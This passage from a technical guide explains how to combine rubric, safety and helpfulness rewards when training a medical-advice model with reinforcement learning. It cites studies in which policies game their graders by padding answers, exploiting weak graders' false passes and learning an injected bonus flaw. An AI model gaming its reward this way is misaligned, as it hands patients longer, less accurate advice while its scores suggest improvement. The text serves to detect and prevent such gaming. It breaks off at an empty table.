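The scores are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights. If a pharmacist prefers the terse answer to the dangerous one, the score differences are +0.2 for accuracy, +1 for safety and −0.8 for helpfulness. All three weights start at 1, so the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. The first update raises the safety weight most, raises the accuracy weight slightly and lowers the helpfulness weight. After fitting, the developers divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

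A few hundred verdicts are probably enough to estimate only three weights, provided the pairs involve real trade-offs. If one answer is at least as good as the other on every quality, any positive weights will rank them correctly, so the verdict provides little information about the right balance. Dangerous answers also need to appear often enough to affect the fit. Otherwise, the weights will mainly reflect everyday choices between brief and fuller answers.

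### Subtracting faults or crediting their absence

A rubric with negative criteria can treat them in two ways. HealthBench subtracts points for each fault:

score = (points for good content − points for faults) / total points for good content

Gunjal and colleagues instead gave credit for avoiding a pitfall, which corresponds to

score = (points for good content + points for faults avoided) / total points of both kinds

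Suppose a rubric has 20 points for good content and 10 for faults.

| Answer | Good content | Faults | Faults subtracted | Absence credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Short, no faults | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Complete, every fault | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Poor, every fault | 5 | 10 | −0.25 | 0.17 |

Crediting the absence of faults gives an empty answer a third of the full reward. If "I don't know" earns a fixed reward of 0, the policy would earn more by writing an empty answer than by admitting that it doesn't know. Crediting also weakens the penalty, since committing every fault lowers the score by 0.33, compared with 0.50 under subtraction. This difference matters as soon as the developers add another reward to the score.

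If GRPO compares only rubric scores for the same question, however, the choice makes no difference. The second score is always two-thirds of the first plus one-third, and GRPO's normalisation removes both the scaling and the shift. The two scores are no longer equivalent if a program raises each answer's negative score to 0. The poor answer then ties with the empty one, so the reward doesn't favour a harmless empty answer over a list of errors. The medicines assistant's developers subtract faults and keep negative scores during training.

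### How a plain sum can make medical answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of rewarding a policy with a weighted sum of many medical criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps and no KL penalty. One language model graded answers against the rubric criteria during training, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained policy on HealthBench in two ways.

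- *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each individual question, similar to the ones used in training.
- *Appropriateness* is the score on general criteria that physicians agreed on, which training didn't use. One asks whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A team that reported only coverage would have concluded that the model had improved. Two language models that compared the answers without a rubric chose the untrained model's answers in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs they decided.

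The trained policy wrote answers about four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another reply, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers could see this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. The last column shows ProRubric, their alternative to the plain sum.

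| Edit | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the reward is a plain sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain one medical term and score about 6 points higher. The medical rubrics listed only things to include, so an answer lost no points for the needless test.

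#### Grouping criteria that belong together

ProRubric changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. In an urgent case, the stages might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

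A group passes only if the answer meets all its criteria and the failure clause doesn't apply. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass. A negative criterion counts as met if the answer avoids the fault, but this adds nothing to the reward unless the whole group passes. An empty answer therefore scores 0, unless a group contains only negative criteria.

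Grouping criteria makes isolated facts less valuable. Suppose a group has three criteria and the policy meets each of the first two 90% of the time. If these are independent, meeting the third earns the group's full weight 81% of the time. If the policy meets each of the first two only 20% of the time, meeting the third earns the full weight 4% of the time.

The table shows the average results of three training runs for each reward.

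| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Plain sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

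Tripling the weight of critical criteria and setting the weights for formatting and duplicates to zero didn't help. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way the criteria were combined was at least part of the problem.

The results are less favourable to ProRubric's particular design. Giving the whole rubric one score from 1 to 10 worked equally well, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding. Partial credit for each group also gave nearly the same result (36.3 and 35.1), so the rule that every criterion must hold isn't essential. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

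A model trained with ProRubric also scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the plain sum. ProRubric still sums rewards across groups, so the policy can gain by adding material, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

Simple imitation did better on both medical measures. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model on example answers selected for their rubric scores raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave a HealthBench score of 35.1, about level with ProRubric's 34.7. But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's stayed at 65.1%. A team should therefore compare against a fine-tuned model before deciding that reinforcement learning is worthwhile.

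Two additions improved the result further:

- A KL penalty with β at 0.01 raised ProRubric's appropriateness to 48.0, while coverage fell to 30.5. With the same penalty, the plain sum reached only 27.9 and 27.7. For a medicines assistant, the lower coverage looks like a price worth paying.
- A criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness to 43.1 with no loss of coverage. The researchers don't count this as part of ProRubric because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria. In a sample from the untrained model's answers, about half of the failures on this criterion were also unjustified.

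The size of these effects depends heavily on the language model used as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's measure). But with a judge from the same family as the training grader, the plain sum's loss of appropriateness was 8 points instead of 28. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, scored all the models lower and rated ProRubric slightly below the grouped original criteria. All three judges scored both kinds of grouping above the plain sum, which is the result a developer can most safely rely on.

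### Conditions that an answer must meet first

Grouping can still let a dangerous answer score highest. The pharmacists could divide the ibuprofen rubric into three groups: giving the two warnings (15 points), telling the patient to ask a professional and not telling her she needn't (20 points), and naming paracetamol without irrelevant advice (8 points). A *gate* instead gives no credit until the answer meets a condition. In this table, the condition is that the answer must not tell the patient she can take both medicines without asking anyone.

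| Answer | Plain sum | Three groups | Gate, then plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings, paracetamol, then "take it for a few days without asking" | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Only "ask your pharmacist" | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| One warning, "ask your pharmacist", paracetamol, advice about salt | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

With three groups, the dangerous answer scores highest because it loses credit only for the group that contains the unsafe advice. Repeating the prohibition in every group's failure clause would fix this but would amount to a gate.

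Meta used an early form of gate for Llama 2, a family of chat models from 2023. It had one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and a rule that switched between them:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is marked as risky or the safety score is below a threshold

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

If the threshold is 0.15, an answer to an ordinary question with a safety score of 0.05 and a helpfulness score of 0.95 earns a reward of 0.05, so helpfulness cannot make up for an obvious danger. But raising the safety score to 0.16 raises the reward to 0.95, so the policy gains much by passing the threshold and nothing by becoming safer after that. On prompts marked as risky, helpfulness never counts, so a bare refusal scores at least as well as a useful answer that is equally safe. Both problems favor a gate that checks for specific dangerous content and then gives full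 credit for a helpful answer.

#### What a gate requires of the grader

Every condition in a gate is another chance for the grader to fail a sound answer. With three conditions that each have a false-fail rate of 5%, about 14% of perfect answers fail if the errors are independent. If failing costs 9, a perfect answer earns on average

0.857 × 1 − 0.143 × 9 = −0.43

The policy would earn more reward by abstaining on every question. For answering to match abstaining, each condition needs a false-fail rate below about 3.4%, so the gate should contain only a few conditions that the grader can check reliably.

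A gate can also leave GRPO with no training signal, because all the answers in a group may earn the same reward. If the policy passes a certain type of question only 5% of the time, all 16 answers will fail in 44% of groups. ProRubric's version with a single group had a similar problem, with identical rewards in about two-thirds of its groups.

One solution is to vary the penalty for failed answers slightly, according to how close each came to passing. An answer that puts the emergency instruction at the end might lose 8 points instead of 9. The developers shouldn't rank failed answers by helpfulness, because that would favour the most detailed dangerous answer. Fine-tuning the model on good examples first also helps, as it does for emergency instructions.

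### Limits on how often something happens

Some requirements apply to the assistant's answers collectively. The pharmacists might accept the assistant declining up to 2% of safe questions, for example. A weighted sum can penalise each refusal, but nobody knows in advance which penalty will produce a 2% refusal rate.

A *constraint* sets the acceptable rate and lets training find the penalty. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied this idea to harmful answers. It trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and sought the highest average helpfulness that kept average harm within a limit. To do this, it used a standard mathematical technique, a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the constraint into a penalty that changes during training:

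reward = helpfulness − μ × harm

The multiplier μ rises when average harm exceeds the limit and falls when average harm is below it. (Papers usually call the multiplier λ, but here λ is the penalty for a false answer.) For example, if the limit is 1% harmful answers and μ starts at 2, a program could add 50 × (measured rate − 1%) to μ after each batch.

| Batch | Harmful answers | Change in μ | New μ |
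|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2% | +0.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 0.5% | −0.25 | 4.25 |

At any moment, this is still a weighted sum, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can weaken μ just as it weakens λ. The constraint also limits only the average rate of dangerous answers. If 5% of questions concern children's doses, the policy could meet the 1% limit while giving dangerous answers to a fifth of those questions and none to the rest. The developers would need a separate limit for each important type of question, with enough questions of that type in each batch to measure the rate.

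The limit also applies only to the harm that the grader detects. If the grader misses 40% of dangerous answers, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.7%. A gate is a better choice for dangerous doses, since the pharmacists wouldn't accept any rate of such errors in exchange for more helpful answers.

### Normalising each reward separately

Even with well-chosen weights, GRPO can lose information when it normalises the total reward. Suppose it compares two answers, and the first gets neither the accuracy mark nor the safety mark. If the second gets one of the marks, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second gets both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1.

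*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes the order of these steps by normalising each reward within the group before weighting the rewards and adding them up. In the example, an answer that gets one mark has an advantage of +1, and an answer that gets both has +2. The method then normalises these sums across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO was tested on a task that required a model to call software tools correctly and in a set format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduced correct formatting to 0%. That omission kept different error penalties distinct in RLEC, but this result shows it can fail when there are several rewards, so it needs a trial run.

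GDPO doesn't preserve the size of an error penalty, because normalising each reward separately removes its scale. A safety reward of −9 for a dangerous answer and 0 for a safe one produces the same advantages as a reward of −1 and 0. Developers would have to set the size of the penalty through the weight, which GDPO applies after normalisation.

#### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways to prioritize one goal over another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving the problem, so the policy quickly learned to be brief and at first became less accurate.

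Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. The policy clearly started to write longer answers only at 0.25. They then gated the length reward on accuracy by giving it only to correct answers. This table averages their results over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Length reward goes to | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
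|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | Any short answer | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | Short, right answers | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Short, right answers | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Making the length reward conditional relaxed the limit more than any change to the reward's weight did, but accuracy clearly improved only with GDPO. With GRPO, small losses on other tests offset a gain on the hardest one. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditional.

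These figures come from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so they may not carry over to medicine, but the underlying difficulty probably does. A policy can learn to write briefly and kindly long before it learns every drug interaction, and rewarding brevity and kindness on their own will encourage pleasant wrong answers. The developers of the medicines assistant therefore reward brevity and tone only when an answer meets the accuracy criteria.

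### Automatic weights and taking turns

Several methods try to avoid choosing fixed weights by hand, but each can reduce the influence of rare safety failures.

ENCORE, whose weight-fitting formula appears above, also proposes a way to set weights without expert verdicts. It gives more weight to rules whose ratings have lower entropy, meaning they are less evenly spread across the scale. Li and colleagues had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, and found that rules with more evenly spread ratings tended to agree less with human preferences. Weights based on this pattern picked the better answer on 88.5% of RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 85.5% for equal weights.

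That experiment tested only the reward model and didn't train a policy. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a rule is reliable. A rule that gives every answer the same score has an entropy of 0 and would receive the highest weight, although its scores can't be used to rank answers. Pharmacists' verdicts are a safer basis for the weights.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights during training. In each batch, it sets each reward's weight in proportion to that reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. This gives less weight to rewards on which most answers already score alike. It also addresses a weakness of GDPO, which can enlarge tiny, meaningless differences in a reward that the policy has nearly mastered. SAW raised GRPO's tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and added less than 3% to training time. The experiments used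 only two rewards at a time.

This adjustment could do harm when applied to safety. If helpfulness has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, safety gets 60% of the total weight when 80% of answers are safe, but only 23% when 99% are safe. Yet the remaining 1% may be the most dangerous errors. SAW lets developers multiply its weights by fixed priorities, but the safety weight would still shrink by the same factor relative to helpfulness.

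Another option is to train on one quality at a time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divided HealthBench's criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The policy trained on one class for a full pass through the data before moving to the next. This method beat a weighted sum at all four Qwen3 sizes tested.

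| Model size (parameters) | Weighted sum | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Lan and colleagues point out that averaging many criteria makes the scores of different answers more similar. GRPO rescales the scores in any case, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The order of the classes also matters. Searching for a good order raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.712 to 0.746, but took about 30% more time.

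The training and test rubrics were of the same kind, so the improvement resembles the rise in coverage in the ProRubric experiment and doesn't show whether the answers became more appropriate. While a policy trains only on completeness, dangerous sentences don't lower its reward. If the medicines assistant's developers used this method, they would need to keep the safety gate at every stage.

### When to use a sum, a gate or a constraint

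To choose, the developers can ask the pharmacists whether anything else in an answer could make up for a particular failure.

| Pharmacists' view | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other qualities can make up for it | Weighted sum | The answer doesn't name paracetamol as an alternative |
| Nothing in the answer can make up for it | Gate | The answer gives a false dose |
| It is acceptable if it happens rarely enough | Constraint | The assistant declines a safe question |

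A gate also requires a grader that can reliably recognise the failure in a single answer. If the grader often rejects sound answers, a large deduction within the sum damages training less than a gate does. The developers can then enforce the rule after training, as with the program that checks every dose before the patient sees it.

For questions that the assistant should answer, the developers combine the methods like this:

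1. An answer with a false dose or interval, advice to take an unsafe combination, or a missing emergency instruction earns −9.
2. An honest "I don't know" earns 0.
3. A refusal initially earns −0.5. The penalty rises if the policy declines more than 2% of safe questions within its scope, but it stays far below 9 so that the policy never prefers guessing a dose to refusing.
4. Any other answer earns its rubric score, with weights fitted to the pharmacists' verdicts. Points for tone and brevity count only if it meets the accuracy criteria.

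Before training, the developers test this reward on edited answers, as in the ProRubric experiment. They take 100 good answers and make four versions of each: one without its most important advice, one with an extra medical term, one with needless advice to go to hospital, and one reworded. Removing the key advice should lower the reward far more than adding the term can raise it, and rewording should barely change it. If the results don't match these expectations, the developers can correct the reward in an afternoon.

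## Training the model and checking that it is not gaming the reward

The developers of the medicines assistant now have questions, graders and a reward that has passed its tests on edited answers. The longer the policy trains on that reward, the more of its remaining faults the policy will learn to exploit. They therefore plan the run around regular checks:

1. Fine-tune the starting model on answers that pharmacists wrote or corrected, including emergency replies and honest abstentions.
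2. Do a short pilot run on a few hundred questions. Pharmacists read the highest-scoring answers and look for any that don't deserve their score.
3. Start the main run and save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, every 25 steps. A step is one batch of questions and the update that follows.
4. Test the checkpoints with measures that play no part in the reward, and keep the best one, which may not be the last.

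### An open recipe

Companies rarely publish the details of such runs. An exception is *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon built its general-purpose model of the same name from an open 106-billion-parameter base model. The team fine-tuned the model on 9 million examples, then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use and, last, human preferences.

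The order of the stages mostly follows how easily a policy could game each reward. Programs check the mathematics and code, so those stages come early. A reward model scores the open-ended answers, and Chang and colleagues left that stage until the end to limit the policy's exposure to a reward it could exploit. Every stage changes the same weights, so later stages can still undo what earlier ones taught, and Chang and colleagues therefore compared each checkpoint with the one before it. They report that this order worked but don't claim it is the best one.

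Fine-tuning also showed that a falling loss is a poor reason to continue training. The loss kept dropping through three passes over the data, but scores on separate tests levelled off during the first pass. The team used a checkpoint from about halfway through.

In the preference stage, the team scored the answers with an open Skywork reward model and collected no new human labels. The main difficulty was choosing the prompts.

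| Prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (public conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness), unfiltered | Coding and instruction following became noticeably worse |
| HelpSteer3 (more varied and complex tasks) | The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following became worse |
| Instruction-following and tool-use tasks | The reward model couldn't reliably tell whether answers met complex requirements |
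| HH-RLHF, filtered | The team used these for the final model |

The filter removed about a third of HH-RLHF, dropping entries whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, and left 75,815 prompts. Training used only the prompts, so the filter probably helped because a broken answer often comes with a broken prompt. Chang and colleagues give no figures for how much the broken entries harmed training, but checking for them is easy enough to be worth doing for any team.

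With the filtered prompts, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard questions and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other tests the team monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. A language model judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect biases it shares with the reward model.

The failed prompts are the more useful result for a specialised assistant. A reward model can do harm on questions it can't score accurately, even if it works well on others. This is another reason for the medicines assistant's developers to use their reward model only for tone.

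### Choosing the settings

Chang and colleagues chose online reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the answers the policy was currently generating. The medicines assistant needs online training for the same reason, and because DPO provides no way to set the size of a penalty.

#### Group size

The number of answers per question varies widely between runs.

| Run | Grader | Answers per question | Longest answer allowed |
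|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air, reasoning | Programs | 16 | 30,000 tokens |
| Rufus-Air, coding | Programs | 64 | 64,000 tokens, later 128,000 |
| Rufus-Air, preferences | Reward model | 5 | 30,000 tokens |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Language model with a rubric | 16 | 2,000 tokens |

A pass-or-fail reward needs larger groups than a reward model does. At the 5% pass rate from the earlier example, every answer fails in 77% of groups of five, 44% of groups of 16 and 4% of groups of 64. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so even a group of five has a best and a worst answer.

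Filtering questions is another way to avoid wasted groups. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, the program sampled four times as many questions as it needed and kept those with an average reward above 0 and no higher than 0.8. The upper limit saves computation on questions the policy already answers correctly most of the time, but it would be a mistake for questions about emergencies. If 15 of 16 replies to an overdose question are right, the average is 0.94 and the filter discards the group, so training never penalizes the one dangerous reply. The medicines assistant's developers apply the upper limit only to questions where an error does little harm.

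#### Length

A fixed length limit would treat a question about storing tablets like one about a complicated interaction. In its reasoning stage, Rufus-Air instead compared the length of each answer with that of the shortest correct one in its group and applied no penalty at or below that length. The medicines assistant can do the same, provided that the answer used for comparison includes everything essential. Suppose three answers with the necessary warning have 90, 120 and 300 words, and one without it has 30. The penalty should apply only above 90 words, because starting it at 30 would reward leaving out the warning.

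In the coding stage, between 11% and 28% of answers in each batch reached the length limit, and the program left them out of the update. After the team doubled the limit, fewer than 0.1% reached it, and both the reward and the test score began rising again. Leaving out cut-off answers is reasonable for unfinished code, but an answer to a patient that is cut off before the emergency instruction should receive the full penalty.

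#### Protecting other skills

Training on medicines alone can weaken skills that the reward doesn't measure, such as following a request to reply in Welsh. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning updates to limit such losses. The medicines assistant's developers also mix in general examples and run a few general tests on every fourth checkpoint.

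They first run each test several times on the starting model to see how much its score varies by chance. Repeated runs of a 30-problem mathematics test on one Rufus-Air checkpoint differed by 4.6 points, so a three-point drop on that test would not show that the model had got worse.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

*Over-optimisation* is continuing to train a model after its answers stop improving along with its reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. When they optimised policies against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, while the large model's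 score rose and then fell.

When they simply picked the best of n answers according to a small model, the large model's score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. For reinforcement learning, the last d becomes ln d.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives a d of 2 and a true score of 1.0, which is the peak. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives a d of 3 and a true score of 0.75. The larger search finds answers that the small model scores higher but the large model scores lower.

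These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but three findings still bear on the choice of settings:

- Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data didn't help, while four times as much data did.
- The true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion.
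- A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on other settings.

The third finding may explain why a KL penalty helped in the ProRubric experiment, where the runs had a fixed number of steps. The penalty may simply have kept the policy closer to its starting point. A team that uses a KL penalty still has to choose a checkpoint.

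*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and related methods, and that correcting for length didn't fix it and might even make it worse.

How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

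√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Allowing more movement than the data can support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data also pays off slowly. If K is large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 15%.

The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. But they tested methods such as picking the best of n answers, not GRPO, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. The theory also assumes that nobody uses information about the answers' quality to choose which pairs to compare, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit from new labels on answers where the grader seems wrong.

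### Exploiting the grader's mistakes

A policy trained with a rubric can exploit either the grader's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions, and separately on 19,806 science questions. GPT-4o mini was the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

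Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the medicines assistant's latest answer about ibuprofen gains credit for three criteria: the kidney warning (8 points), the reduced effect of ramipril (7) and paracetamol as an alternative (5). If the whole panel finds that the answer never mentions the kidneys, the exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%.

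| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before medical training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.319, at step 350 |
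| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. By step 450, the policy had also lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench. Exploitation rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

The trend is more informative than the level. A grader that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria even if the policy isn't learning to exploit it, so a steady 15–21% doesn't show that the policy was gaming the strong grader. A rise from 39% to 65% is much harder to explain without gaming.

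Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly marked a criterion as met, and sorted them by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted something on roughly the right subject. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three causes made up nearly the same share of each grader's errors. Clearer criteria should therefore help both graders. For example, "States that taking both can harm the kidneys" is harder to satisfy by implication than "addresses kidney safety".

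In the medical check before training, the weak grader made only about twice as many false passes as the strong one. The gap probably grew during training because the policy learned to produce answers that the weak grader misjudged. This is another reason to recheck the grader on later answers.

### Exploiting the rubric's omissions

The strong grader didn't prevent a different problem, which appeared when Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy's answers before and after training with that grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The judges also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

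| Quality | Before training | After training | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

They attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The increase was largest for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

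Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might mislead. HealthBench's rubrics are somewhat more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion, and the decline on its questions was smaller. This fits the explanation, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

The answers contained more false claims partly because they contained more claims. For the same question, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria had more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. This matters for the correctness ratings because the judges' instructions tied them to the number of errors. Judges also had to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The 78.4% partly reflects that preference, though pharmacists would probably agree with it.

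The study is also limited by its use of language models as judges and its single training run per setting, and it found only a correlation between the rubrics' balance and the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults and updating rubrics during training, but they didn't test these changes. ProRubric's alternative, grouping the criteria, has been tested, but it recovered only part of the lost quality.

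### Deciding when to stop

The training reward can't be used to choose the checkpoint, because it may still be rising while the answers get worse. In the invented results below for the medicines assistant, pharmacists compared 200 pairs of answers at each checkpoint without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Step | Training grader | Second grader, same rubrics | Pharmacists prefer it to the starting model | Average words |
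|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | n/a | 120 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 71% | 135 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 58% | 190 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 44% | 280 |

The training grader scores step 300 highest and the second grader scores step 200 highest, but the developers keep step 100. The second grader can expose the training grader's mistakes, but it uses the same rubrics, so it misses anything they omit. Only the pharmacists' comparison, made without a rubric, shows that the answers were already getting worse by step 200.

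Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no second grader. The policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With the weak medical grader, across three sizes of policy, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint chosen by the training reward.

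The saving is therefore small, and the gap can't reveal an omission in the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap is most useful for deciding which checkpoints the pharmacists should compare.

The same experiment suggests that putting the rubric in the prompt is a simpler way to improve the answers. Before any training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training against the weak grader raised the score without the rubric only to 0.38. A question's factual criteria give away the answer, so they can't go into the prompt when patients use the assistant. But the developers can include the general criteria on tone, scope and emergencies before they spend anything on training.

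### How a shortcut spreads

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately adding a known flaw to the reward. One language model scored each answer against a rubric. Another checked for a chosen feature, and any answer that had it earned a bonus of 0.5. Comparing the rewards with and without the bonus showed when the policy had learned to exploit the flaw.

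They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and gave a bonus for one of four features in each run. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows the step at which exploitation began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

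| Questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
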